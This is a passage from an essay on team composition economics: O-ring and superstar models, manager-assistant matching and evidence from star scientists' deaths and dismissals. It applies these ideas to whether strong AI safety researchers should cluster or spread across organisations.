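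Highly skilled people work in both the O-ring and foolproof sectors. Suppose the foolproof sector can employ 100 units of skill before its wage per unit falls to what a person with a skill of 1 earns in O-ring work. Fifty people with a skill of 0.9 supply 45 of those units. Fifty-five people with a skill of 1 supply the rest, because the foolproof sector pays them more than O-ring work until all 100 units are filled. So a very able person in a routine job may be in the right place. Jones gives the example of a Harvard law graduate who takes a third of the cases in a rural town while a dozen lawyers from less prestigious schools share the others. A merger between two huge companies is different, because adding more low-skilled lawyers can't make up for a lack of highly skilled ones.

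When a team's output is the sum of its members' skills, it doesn't matter who works with whom. *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026) reaches a related result for firms whose output depends on the average skill of their staff. Many different mixes of people give the same average, so the model doesn't determine which mix a firm should hire.

Foolproof operations would change the decision about the two strong researchers. Suppose each organisation could hire two operators with a skill of 0.5 and get the same result as from one flawless operator. The two researchers would then produce 0.9 each in separate organisations, or 1.8 in total. Putting both in one organisation would yield at most 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, because the other organisation would have a weaker researcher. Neither should leave research, however good she is at operations, provided the organisations can afford the extra staff.

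Operations jobs include both kinds of work. Two ordinary assistants can book as many rooms and flights as one excellent assistant, but they may be no help with a legal problem that could close the organisation. The O-ring argument for a strong head of operations therefore depends on how much of the job is like the legal problem. Similarly, an earlier version of Kremer's paper assumed that skills multiply among managers and professionals but make no difference in unskilled tasks. It found that the best managers work with one another and also supervise the largest number of unskilled workers.

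Jones calls perfect replacement a stark case and cites research by Hendricks that found workers of different skill levels to be good but imperfect substitutes. Organisations can also change which tasks are critical. Benzell and Fradkin observe that the space shuttle was once the only way into space, but there are now two or three ways, with different weak links.

Collins's more basic objection is that modern growth comes mainly from great ideas and much less from avoiding mistakes. A weak colleague may add nothing to a great idea without ruining it. Collins still expects innovative people to gain from working together, but by improving one another's ideas rather than by avoiding mistakes.

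### Linked mistakes

Multiplying skills also assumes that one person's mistakes are independent of another's. The O-ring failures in the Challenger accident were not independent, because the first helped to cause the second. The joint had two O-rings, and according to the Presidential Commission, the second was there to seal it if the first did not. From December 1982 the O-rings were nevertheless labelled "Criticality 1", which meant that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, the first ring was too cold to seal the joint on the morning of the launch, and the hot gas that escaped past it began to erode the second.

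Linked mistakes can strengthen the case for clustering. The four people in the earlier example have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If both members of each pair must succeed, and their failures coincide as far as possible, each pair succeeds as often as its weaker member. Clustering then yields 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and mixing yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The advantage of clustering grows from 0.16 to 0.40 because equally skilled people who are paired together now fail on the same occasions instead of on different ones.

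The case does weaken if colleagues repair each other's mistakes. Suppose that someone who has done her own task well also puts right a colleague's mistake with probability r. The pair's chance of success is then

q₁q₂ + r[q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)]

If r is zero, this formula is the O-ring model, and if r is 1, one person's success is enough. The cross derivative is 1 − 2r, so clustering is better when colleagues repair fewer than half of each other's mistakes, and mixing is better when they repair more. An organisation therefore gains less from grouping its strongest researchers together if researchers check one another's code thoroughly than if mistakes go straight into the result.

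### When skill is hard to judge

Grouping people by skill requires knowing how skilled they are. If the four people pair up at random, the two strong people have a one in three chance of working together, and expected output is 0.95, compared with 1.06 if they are always paired. Hiring errors also reduce output most on strong teams, so those teams should be willing to spend more on trial projects and interviews.

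Kremer supposes that employers see only a test score, which reflects both skill and luck. They therefore assume that a person's true skill is somewhere between the score and the group's average. If skill and luck account for equal shares of the variation in scores, someone who scores 0.95 in a group that averages 0.80 has a typical skill of about 0.87. Employers then put people with similar scores together, but each team still contains a range of skill because the scores partly reflect luck.

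Imperfect matching reduces the incentive to train. With perfect matching, a person who becomes more skilled gets more skilled colleagues and earns the full benefit, but with imperfect matching, part of the benefit goes to colleagues who happen to have the same score. People therefore train less than would be best for everyone. Each person also gains more from training when others train, because her future colleagues are likely to be better. Kremer concludes that education subsidies can have a multiplied effect, since people who respond to them give others a reason to train as well. If the effect is strong enough, two groups that started out alike could end up at very different levels of skill.

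Even with perfect information, people can only work with those who are available. Kremer points out that Fred Astaire was born in Nebraska and Ginger Rogers in Missouri, and they had to go to New York to meet. Skill is often specific to one kind of task, so someone exceptional may need a large population to find a close match. In a field as small as AI safety, the best operator an outstanding research team can find may be well below its own standard, however carefully it hires.

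## What changes when one person's skill counts for more than a colleague's?

In the O-ring model, every worker's skill carries the same weight, so output rises by 1 per cent if any one of them becomes 1 per cent more skilled. But a research lead who picks a bad question can waste the work of everyone under her, and even an excellent assistant can do little to save the project. When skill counts for more in some roles than in others, a strong person may do the most good by leading weaker colleagues, even if their tasks are complements.

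### One performance, many listeners

The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* recounts that the economist Sherwin Rosen wrote *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why the best performers earn far more than those just below them, although most of the audience can barely tell them apart. He gave two reasons. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre singers can't replace a great one. One performance can also serve many people at little extra cost, for example through a recording.

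Suppose two researchers each teach an introduction to AI safety. The better course is worth 1.0 to each student, the other is worth 0.9, and nobody takes both. If they teach in person and each has room for 20 students, they produce 20 and 18. If they put their courses online for 10,000 students, the gap in talent is the same, but everyone can take the better course, so its teacher produces 10,000 and the other produces nothing.

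The better teacher adds only 1,000 of the 10,000 units of value her students get, because without her they would take the second-best course and get 9,000. The other teacher adds nothing while her course is available, however good his is, and would do more good by teaching a different subject.

Rosen's model matches talent to an audience and includes no co-workers. It supports giving the best person the widest reach, but by itself it gives no reason for stars to work together. Two stars who serve the same audience are substitutes in the economic sense, because the audience needs only one of them. Star scientists may also make their colleagues more productive, but the model leaves that effect out.

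Reach and income also don't always rise together. Adler points out in *Stardom and Talent* that in Rosen's model, an artist who is much better than everyone else will usually charge a high price and sell to only part of the audience. If many artists are equally good, one of them may serve the whole market, but competition keeps her price down to her costs and she stays poor. To be both extremely popular and extremely rich, she has to be better than the rest by just the right amount. A researcher who publishes her work for free may therefore have an enormous reach that her salary doesn't reflect.

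The spread of television gives some of the clearest evidence that reach affects rewards. In *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) presents Koenig's study of American entertainers between 1940 and 1970. Before television, a performance usually had an audience of a few hundred people at most. The first stations filmed live in their own regions, so many places had their own stars until videotape made national programmes practical in the mid-1950s.

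Koenig compared local labour markets with different numbers of television stations. Each local station more than tripled the potential audience of the area's largest show and raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by 10 to 15 per cent. The share of entertainers among the top 1 per cent of American earners roughly doubled, while the number of entertainers in middling-paid jobs fell. Local performers had not suddenly become more talented, so the larger audience is the likely cause. Top pay still grew far more slowly than the audience, rising about 11 or 12 per cent each time the audience doubled.

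### More staff for better managers

A manager's talent can affect many people through the staff and money she controls. Lucas (1978) and Rosen (1982) modelled this effect. Kremer and Maskin describe a closely related model in which several less skilled subordinates can replace one highly skilled subordinate, but no number of weak managers can replace a good one. The most skilled people therefore become managers, and the better a manager is, the more people she supervises (her span of control).

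In a simple version, an organisation's output is M × √L, where M is the manager's skill and L is the total skill of her staff. If each unit of staff skill costs w, the organisation should hire until another unit adds exactly w to output:

M / (2√L) = w, so L = (M / 2w)²

A manager who is 10 per cent more skilled should therefore have 21 per cent more staff. The output left after paying them, M²/4w, is also 21 per cent larger.

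The staff's skills add up, so it doesn't matter who works for which manager. Strong people should lead larger teams of ordinary colleagues, and the model gives no reason to cluster them. However, M stands for skill at managing rather than skill at research.

### The best executive in the largest firm

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), take the sizes of firms as given and ask which chief executive should run which firm. In their basic model, an executive with talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a firm of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. Suppose one firm is larger than another (S₁ > S₂) and one executive is more talented than another (T₁ > T₂). Putting the better executive in the larger firm then produces more in total than the opposite arrangement, and the difference is

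C(S₁ − S₂)(T₁ − T₂)

Becker's swap argument about marriage partners also applies to matching executives with firms. Firm size and executive talent are complements, so the best executive should run the largest firm.

Gabaix and Landier then fitted the model to data on large American firms. They calculated that replacing the 250th most talented executive with the most talented one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, or $8 million for a firm worth $50 billion. Yet the top executive earns over 500 per cent more than the 250th, because even a tiny proportional improvement is worth a lot in a very large firm. By the same logic, a huge pay offer to an AI researcher may reflect the size of the project more than a large lead in skill.

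The 0.016 per cent estimate depends on the model, since nobody observed executives changing places. It also depends on the assumption that pay reflects talent. Gabaix and Landier discuss the rival view that executives exploit weak boards to overpay themselves. If that explained part of the pay gap, the difference in talent would be even smaller than they estimate.

Their model fits recent decades fairly well. Between 1980 and 2003, the pay of American chief executives and the market value of large firms both rose sixfold. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat followed both through the financial crisis. From 2007 to 2009, firm value fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent. But Autor notes that pay did not track firm size this way over a longer period.

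A strong leader can get more resources either by moving to a large organisation, as in Gabaix and Landier's model, or by having her organisation grow around her, as in Lucas's. Gabaix and Landier object that Lucas's approach usually predicts the wrong relation between firm size and pay. This objection concerns corporate salaries, and donors to a nonprofit can still choose to expand a well-led organisation.

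The loss from a top leader's departure depends on who can move up. Suppose three leaders have talents of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and run organisations of size 100, 50 and 20. If each organisation's output is its size times its leader's talent, total output is 169.1. The best leader leaves, and the only available newcomer has a talent of 0.97. If the newcomer takes her job directly, output falls by 3. If the other two leaders each move to the next larger organisation and the newcomer runs the smallest, output falls by only 1.7. Autor describes a model by Terviö (2008) that measures a person's contribution by the loss after everyone has moved.

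### A lead and an assistant

In these management models, subordinates are interchangeable apart from how much work they do. Kremer and Maskin consider a case in which an assistant's quality also can't be replaced by quantity. A team has one lead and one assistant, and its output is

assistant's skill × (lead's skill)²

The lead's skill counts twice, as if the lead did two of the three tasks in an O-ring project. Output is the lead's skill squared times the assistant's skill, so the team produces more if the stronger member leads. With skills of 0.9 and 0.5, it produces 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 if the stronger member leads and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 if the weaker one does.

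Now suppose there are two strong people with skill H and two weaker people with skill L, and they form two teams. If the strong work together and the weaker work together, total output is H³ + L³. If each strong person leads a weaker one, it is 2LH². Mixing is therefore better when

H³ + L³ < 2LH²

Let r be the weaker people's skill as a share of the stronger people's, L/H. Dividing by H³ and moving everything to one side gives

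r³ − 2r + 1 < 0

which factorises into

(r − 1)(r² + r − 1) < 0

Since r is less than 1, the first bracket is negative, so the second must be positive, which happens when r is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Mixing is better if the weaker people have more than about 62 per cent of the stronger people's skill, and clustering is better if they have less. Kremer and Maskin's paper reverses this condition in one sentence, but its first lemma matches the algebra here.

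The table gives total output when the two strong people have a skill of 0.9.

| Weaker people's skill | Share of the strong people's skill | Clustering | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 89% | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 0.70 | 78% | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 0.556 | 62% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 56% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 33% | 0.76 | 0.49 |

The four people from the first example, with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, should still cluster, but the advantage of clustering falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If the weaker two improved to 0.6, mixing would be better by about 0.03.

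Because the tasks are complements, a strong lead gains most from a strong assistant. But a strong person's skill counts only once when she assists, and it would count twice if she led another team. When the gap in skill is moderate, this second effect is larger, so the two strong people should lead separate teams. When the gap is wide, a weak assistant holds back a strong lead so much that the two strong people should work together.

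Suppose the researcher choosing between employers would be an assistant on the strong team but the lead at the weaker organisation, and that she and the strong team's lead both have a skill of 0.9. If everyone else available has a skill of 0.6, she adds more at the weaker organisation (0.27) than on the strong team (0.24). If everyone else has a skill of 0.5, she adds more on the strong team (0.32) than at the weaker organisation (0.28). In the second case, she is a bigger improvement on the lead the weaker organisation would otherwise have, but the assistant she would work with there is also less skilled.

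### Where Becker's rule still holds

Mixing can give a higher total here even though the cross derivative is positive, because putting two strong people on one team means that a weaker person must lead the other. Becker's result doesn't rule this out, since it concerns matching two fixed groups, or people whose roles are interchangeable. Once the leads are fixed, Becker's result applies again. If the leads have skills of 0.9 and 0.7 and the assistants 0.6 and 0.4, pairing the better assistant with the better lead gives a total of 0.68 instead of 0.62.

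When people of different skill levels work together, total output can be higher if the strongest person leads someone in the middle rather than the weakest. Take four people with skills of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. They produce 0.998 in total if the strongest leads the weakest and the other two work together, but 1.032 if the strongest leads one of the people at 0.8 and the other person at 0.8 leads the weakest. In the second arrangement, the two people in the middle are equally skilled, but one is an assistant and the other a lead. Kremer and Maskin give the example of a business graduate who can take either a junior post at an investment bank or a more senior one at a less prestigious firm.

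### How much does the lead count?

The 62 per cent threshold depends on the lead's skill counting twice, which Kremer and Maskin assumed to make the calculations easier. If it counts one and a half times, the threshold is about 72 per cent, and if it counts three times, it is about 54 per cent. The threshold never falls below 50 per cent, however much the lead's skill counts. When it counts for far more than the assistant's, teams with a weaker lead produce almost nothing by comparison, so the choice is between one strong lead with a strong assistant and two strong leads with weaker assistants. The second is better only if two weaker assistants together contribute more than one strong one.

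Skill in these comparisons means what someone contributes as an assistant, so a weaker person at 62 per cent does the assistant's job 62 per cent as well. An organisation could estimate this from trial work more easily than it could estimate how much a lead's judgement counts.

Kremer and Maskin use the model to explain why workers of different skill became less likely to share an employer. In their account, as the gap in skill widens, firms that employ both high- and low-skill workers, such as General Motors, give way to firms that employ only one kind, such as Microsoft or McDonald's. In France, the correlation between the log wages of people in the same business unit rose from 0.36 in 1986 to 0.44 in 1992. Among production workers in American factories, the correlation between wages in the same plant rose from 0.76 in 1975 to 0.80 in 1986. American states with a wider range of education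 also had workplaces more segregated by education.

These trends fit the model, but they don't show that leads count for more than assistants. Firms that contract out their cleaning, for example, would also look more segregated, because the cleaners would work for another company.

Unequal roles may also explain why basketball's stars play for different teams. Fradkin raised this as a counterexample to O-ring clustering in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, after Benzell offered LeBron James's move to Miami as a case of the best players wanting to play together. Fradkin said most superstars don't want to play with too many others, because what is best for the player differs from what is best for the team, and Benzell accepted that this would count against Kremer's model. They also discussed whether stars get in each other's way, which may also happen in a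 research team where three people want to set the direction.

### Experts and the questions others can't answer

A lead can also work with many people by helping only when they are stuck. Garicano (2000) modelled an organisation as a hierarchy of knowledge, in which less expert workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to experts. Boerma and colleagues say such models assume that knowledge is cumulative, so an expert can solve every problem that a less skilled colleague can. Such a hierarchy is a reasonable first model of mentoring, at least of the part that consists of answering questions.

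Suppose each junior researcher works on 100 problems a year. An expert can answer a question in a tenth of the time it takes to work on a whole problem, so she can answer 1,000 a year. If the juniors can solve 60 per cent of their problems, each has 40 questions for her, and she can support 25 juniors. If they can solve 80 per cent, each has only 20 questions, and she can support 50 juniors. The table shows how many problems each group of juniors solves in a year, with and without an expert.

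| | 25 juniors who can solve 60% | 50 juniors who can solve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Expert who can solve 85% | 2,125 | 4,250 |
| Expert who can solve 95% | 2,375 | 4,750 |

If both experts are available, the better one should support the stronger juniors. The two groups then solve 6,875 problems, compared with 6,625 if the experts swap groups. The stronger juniors already know most of what the lesser expert knows, and need someone who can solve the harder problems. But if the better expert is the only one available, she should support the weaker juniors, because she adds 875 solved problems there and only 750 with the stronger juniors.

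Each group in this example mixes people of very different skill, as every hierarchy does, so the question of clustering is which expert supports which juniors. Boerma and colleagues explain that cumulative knowledge makes the skills of experts and juniors complements, so total output is highest when the better experts work with the better juniors.

This result differs from the earlier example of backups, where mixing was even better when the stronger person could catch everything the weaker one could. In that example, each person worked with only one colleague, and both checked the same thing. Here the expert has limited time and sees only the questions that juniors can't answer, so better juniors leave her time to help more people. In Boerma and colleagues' own model, by contrast, less skilled workers can sometimes solve problems that more skilled ones can't, and strong people then don't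 belong together.

Questions also have to be quick to answer. If each one took the expert a fifth of the time needed to solve a whole problem, she could support only half as many people. She would also support fewer people if juniors couldn't tell when they were stuck, because she would have to check all their work.

The juniors in this example don't learn from the expert's answers. If her help raised the first group from 60 to 80 per cent, each junior would need half as much of her time, and she could take on another 25. Kremer and Maskin, by contrast, raise the possibility that weaker workers who no longer share workplaces with stronger ones would have fewer chances to learn from them, which would widen the gap in skill and separate the two groups further. So in their lead-and-assistant model, clustering that produces more this year could make mixing less attractive later.

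### Talent, position and luck

The case for concentrating resources on a few people depends on how unequal their contributions are. Success varies widely among entertainers and chief executives, for example, but it depends on position as well as talent. Suppose two leaders with talents of 1.00 and 0.99 run organisations of size 100 and 20, and each organisation's output is its size times its leader's talent. The first organisation produces 100 and the second 19.8. Someone who judged the leaders by output might think the first was five times as good, although she is only 1 per cent better.

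Chance can also produce stars. If a research project succeeds only when ten independent things go right, and each has an even chance, about one project in a thousand succeeds. Among a thousand equally able researchers who each try once, one would probably stand out. Her next project would be no more likely to succeed than anyone else's.

Adler doubts that superstars owe their position to greater talent, and believes that many artists are good enough to be stars. People enjoy art more when they can talk about it with others, so an artist who happens to start out slightly better known can attract more and more admirers. Researchers may gain attention in a similar way if people prefer to read work their colleagues are discussing. If so, a large audience is poor evidence that a researcher is better than a less famous one.

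Even so, the person at the top may matter a great deal to an organisation. Cao and Cao (2025), in *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown*, studied Canadian firms from 2003 to 2015. They treated the highest-paid person in each firm, who might be a manager or a chief scientist, as having a separate role from everyone else. Firms with better top workers also tended to have better staff. Measured productivity fell over the period, and Cao and Cao attribute the whole decline to a fall in the quality of top workers, since the firms' technology improved.

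But Cao and Cao infer these workers' quality from pay, after allowing for differences between employers, so a well-paid person who was lucky early in her career might look more skilled than she is. They also note that their result can be expressed in terms of the other workers' quality and how well those workers match with the top person. The result is therefore weak evidence that replacing the top person alone would restore productivity.

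A hiring organisation needs to know how much candidates' future performance will differ, and their past results may exaggerate the difference. It also has to find the good candidates. Autor describes another model by Terviö (2009), in which nobody knows how good an actor is until the actor has made a film, after which everyone knows. In Autor's worked example, talent is spread evenly between 0 and 100, each film costs $4 million, and an actor can make up to 16 films.

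If newcomers can't pay to appear in their first film, studios keep every actor who turns out to be at least average, because an actor known to be a 55 is a better bet than a newcomer who may be worse. If newcomers could pay $1.5 million for that first film, studios would try many more of them and keep only those above 80. The share of actors who are newcomers would rise from 12 to 25 per cent, the average quality of films would rise from 72 to 80, and the best actors' earnings would fall from $4 million to $1 million a film.

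In the first case, too few people have had a chance to show what they can do, so the average film is worse, yet stars earn more. Autor concludes that talent is expensive to discover rather than fundamentally scarce. Some of the apparent shortage of excellent AI safety researchers could have the same cause. An organisation that gives an unknown researcher her first project pays for the trial, but another organisation can hire her if she turns out to be excellent.

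## Do strong colleagues make each other more productive?

Whether strong people should work together depends on how colleagues affect one another's work. The models so far rest on assumptions about this effect, not measurements. Most of the measurements come from science and invention, because publications and patents record who worked with whom. They bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: stars may raise their colleagues' output, two strong people may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, as Kremer's model predicts, and strong people may simply choose to work with each other.

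Whether clustering raises total output depends only on the claim about strong pairs. Suppose two stars would each write 10 papers a year alone, and two other scientists would write 4 each. They work in pairs, and only a star changes her partner's output. The table shows total papers a year for three possible versions of this effect.

| What a star does for her partner | Stars together | Stars apart |
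|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 paper, whoever the partner is | 30 | 30 |
| Raises the partner's output by 10 per cent | 30 | 28.8 |
| Adds 2 papers for a less productive partner, 0.5 for another star | 29 | 32 |

A star helps her colleagues in every row, but clustering is better only when she raises each colleague's output by the same percentage, because a tenth of 10 papers is more than a tenth of 4. Stars might also prefer each other's company in every row, so we can't infer which row is right from seeing them work together.

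### When a star dies

Scientists choose their collaborators, so those with star coauthors may have been unusually good to begin with. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) got round this problem by studying the coauthors of stars who died suddenly. From a list of 10,349 elite life scientists, they found 112 who died unexpectedly at 67 or younger while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these stars' coauthors at American medical schools and compared them with similar coauthors of stars who had not died. The bereaved coauthors' output, with each paper weighted by the standing of its journal, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

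The missing joint papers explain only part of this loss, because the coauthors also published about 5 per cent less with other people. Coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 12 per cent, and coauthors of heavily cited stars lost more than coauthors of less cited ones. Neither the size of the star's grants nor working at the same institution made such a difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. They call the case circumstantial, since they could not rule out that stars had also helped get their coauthors' papers past journal editors.

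Only about 8 per cent of the coauthors belonged to the scientific elite, so the study mostly measures how stars affect less eminent colleagues. A test of complementarity would compare the losses of stronger and weaker surviving coauthors. If both members of a team must succeed, the stronger survivors should lose more, as in the earlier teams of two. If either member's success is enough, they should lose less. An average loss of 5 to 8 per cent is consistent with either pattern.

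The loss was smaller for coauthors further into their careers, and for those 25 years in, it was too small to distinguish from zero. This favours mixing generations, since a star may do more good among younger scientists than among her peers if the younger ones gain most from her. However, a long career isn't the same as skill.

A star's own record may also be a poor guide to her value as a colleague. Oettl rated how helpful eminent immunologists were by how often other scientists thanked them in papers. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) reports that when a highly helpful scientist died, the quality of coauthors' work fell, but not the quantity. An organisation that hires for publications alone could miss such people.

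*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a star's death, collaborators published fewer articles in the star's field, but people who had not worked with the star published markedly more. The average increase was 8 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, according to SIOE, a society for institutional and organisational economics. These additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from scientists new to the field. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader while she was alive. A star's value to her field may therefore be smaller than her value to her coauthors, and a close group of stars could deter outsiders even more.

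### Colleagues, coauthors and students

Stars' deaths are better evidence about coauthors than about department colleagues, most of whom never wrote a paper with the star. Dismissals of academics in Nazi Germany allow a test of the effect on departments. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6 per cent of university physicists, 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Some departments lost nobody, while a few mathematics departments lost more than half of their staff.

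In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger followed the scientists who stayed, using records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician who taught at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938. Those who lost department colleagues did no worse afterwards than those who lost none. The same was true when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The published version (2011) concludes that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

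Losing a coauthor of average quality did cut a scientist's output, by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, and losing a better one cut it by more. The whole effect came from pairs who had written together in the previous four years. Many of these coauthors worked at different universities, so the effect depended on joint projects rather than on sharing a building.

The ease of working with anyone by email does not seem to explain this, because Waldinger found no local effect in the 1920s and 1930s either, when scientists at different universities relied on frequent letters. Agrawal et al. suggest that colleagues may matter more today than they did then, because teams now do much more of the work in science. Even so, when a star died, American coauthors at the same institution lost no more productivity than those elsewhere, although their institutions may have compensated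 them in some way.

The dismissals hurt doctoral students far more than professors. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) covers everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Before the dismissals, outstanding students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin, so a simple comparison of departments would have mixed the effect of the department with the talent of its students. The dismissals help separate the two because they lowered the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students.

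Waldinger measured a department's quality by its professors' citations. A rise of one standard deviation in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The average student received about 11 lifetime citations, and the same rise in quality added 6.3. Losing its best professors can therefore make a department's students less successful, even if the remaining professors publish as much as before.

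This is good evidence that strong people help those they train. It gives an organisation a reason to put its best researchers where they can teach juniors, but no particular reason to put them together. Evidence of complementarity would also have to show that the most able students lost the most, and these estimates are averages over all students.

### Better recruits

Departments that hire a star usually improve afterwards. Agrawal and colleagues studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology, which published 149,947 articles between 1980 and 2008. They compared departments before and after a star arrived, using departments that had not hired one as a control. Output per scientist rose by 46 per cent after the star arrived.

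Most of the improvement came from new recruits, whose average quality rose by more than 64 per cent after the star arrived. Scientists who were already there produced no more overall than before. Those who worked on topics related to the star's became more productive, while those who worked on unrelated topics became less productive relative to them. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the star drew money and posts away from other areas. In their model, a department has a fixed number of posts to fill, and a star attracts good applicants in her own field, so other fields get fewer of the new hires.

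Better recruitment can raise a department's average without making anyone more productive. Suppose a department of ten people who each produce 1 unit recruits ten more who each produce 2, instead of ten who would each have produced 1. Its output per person rises to 1.5, but the departments that would otherwise have hired the better recruits lose as much as this one gains. Agrawal and colleagues interpret their own results mainly this way. An organisation may therefore be wise to recruit a star even if the field gains little from her move.

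They also note that a large gift or a new building could lead a department both to hire a star and to improve. Their further tests are consistent with the star causing the improvement, but they don't claim to have proved it.

The effect on recruitment was strongest outside the highest-ranked departments, which might favour spreading stars out. In the paper's model, a star also raises existing colleagues' output by a larger percentage where she adds more to the department's stock of knowledge. Suppose a colleague's output rises by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent added to the stock. A star who adds 20 per cent to a small department's stock then raises her colleagues' output by about 4 per cent. In a department ten times as large, she adds only 2 per cent to the stock and raises her colleagues' output by about 0.4 per cent. But the large department has ten times as many colleagues, so if they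 are equally productive, the total gain is about the same in both places.

Germany's dismissals produced a similar pattern. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the loss of scientists with the damage from wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by a quarter as much, and the effect did not last. The dismissal of stars did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other successful scientists. So stars had no measurable effect on their colleagues' productivity, but they had a large effect on who joined the department later.

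Strong people can keep gathering in the same places after the benefit has shrunk. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of economics departments by Kim, Morse and Zingales, who found that the productivity gain from working beside talented colleagues had fallen over time. The most productive economists still tended to gather at the top departments. One possible reason is reputation, since a post at a famous department impresses people even if it doesn't improve their research.

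In *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2013) found that the top fifth of evolutionary biology departments produced about 75 per cent of the field's publications, weighted by citations, in 1980 and about 60 per cent in 2000. The share produced by the top fifth of individual scientists rose over the same period, so the best scientists came to account for more of the field's output without gathering in the same few departments.

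### What pairs produce

Unlike these studies, *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) directly compares strong pairs with mixed ones, by following people as they move between teams. In team sports, analysts estimate a player's contribution from how results change when she replaces someone and the rest of the team stays the same. Bonhomme applies the same idea to coauthors and also uses their solo work.

He studied 4,825 economists who each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999, and scored each article by the quality of its journal. He also studied 1,871 inventors with at least five American patents in computers and communications from the same years, and measured each patent by its citations. He divided each group into four types and estimated the average output of each type working alone and of each pair of types working together. The top type contains 29 per cent of the economists and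 17 per cent of the inventors, so it includes many strong people, not just a few stars.

A joint article by two top economists scores 23.3 on average, one by two economists of the type just below scores 3.8, and one by a mixed pair scores 10.1. If two economists of each type work in pairs, clustering yields a total of 27.2 and mixing yields 20.2. For inventors, the corresponding totals are 140.3 and 106.6 citations. Clustering the top two types produces about a third more in both groups.

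Bonhomme's estimates also allow a rough test of Kremer's model. If skills multiply, as in that model, a mixed pair's output should be the square root of the product of the two matched pairs' outputs, and if skills add, it should be their average. The table compares both predictions with the estimates.

| Top type's partner | If skills add | If skills multiply | Bonhomme's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
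| Economist, second-highest type | 13.6 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Economist, third-highest type | 12.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Economist, lowest type | 12.0 | 3.7 | 11.3 |
| Inventor, second-highest type | 70.1 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
| Inventor, third-highest type | 61.9 | 34.8 | 29.7 |
| Inventor, lowest type | 60.4 | 29.6 | 14.0 |

Four of the six estimates are close to what multiplication predicts. The lowest type of inventor is an even worse partner than the O-ring model implies, while the lowest type of economist is a better one. These economists write slightly worse articles alone than the type above them but do much better with a top coauthor. Perhaps some of them have skills that are useful mainly in a team.

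Bonhomme calculates that total output would be highest if top economists worked with each other but lower types were mixed. Two economists of the lowest type produce 0.59 together, and so do two of the next type up, but one of each produces 0.84. He finds much the same for inventors, though top inventors actually work together less consistently than they would in the assignment with the highest output.

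Bonhomme builds on work by Ahmadpoor and B. F. Jones (2019), who found that a team's impact depends more on its lower-impact member than on its higher-impact one. This is close to a weak-link effect, though it needn't be as strong as when skills multiply. The harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), is one average that leans towards the lower number. For skills of 0.9 and 0.5 it is 0.64, while the ordinary average is 0.70. With two people at each level, clustering yields 1.40 in total and mixing yields 1.29, so clustering produces 9 per cent more, compared with 18 per cent more when skills multiply.

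### More than the sum of their parts?

The top economists' joint articles score 23.3, while a top economist writing alone scores 14.9. Two of them writing an article each would score 29.9 in total, so they produce more together only if a joint article takes each of them less than about 78 per cent of the time of a solo one. Bonhomme didn't measure how much time or effort working in a team takes, so his estimates can show who should work with whom but not how many people should work alone.

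The case for clustering also depends on how much more the best work is worth. A journal score of 20 might be worth twice as much as a score of 10, or only a little more. If value rises by the same amount whenever the score doubles, the arrangement with the higher product of scores is better. Mixing the top two types of economist is then slightly better, because 10.1 × 10.1 is more than 23.3 × 3.8. The top inventors should still work together on that scale. People who believe a few outstanding results account for most of a field's progress have more reason to cluster than people who think solid work is nearly as useful.

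Bonhomme's method also treats team members as having equal roles, so it can't show whether a strong person did better as a lead with a weaker assistant. That was the case in which mixing could beat clustering even though the tasks were complements. The method also doesn't allow for a pair getting better at working together over time. Jaravel and colleagues call this kind of gain "team-specific capital", and an organisation loses it when it separates two people, whatever their skill.

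### Changing employers

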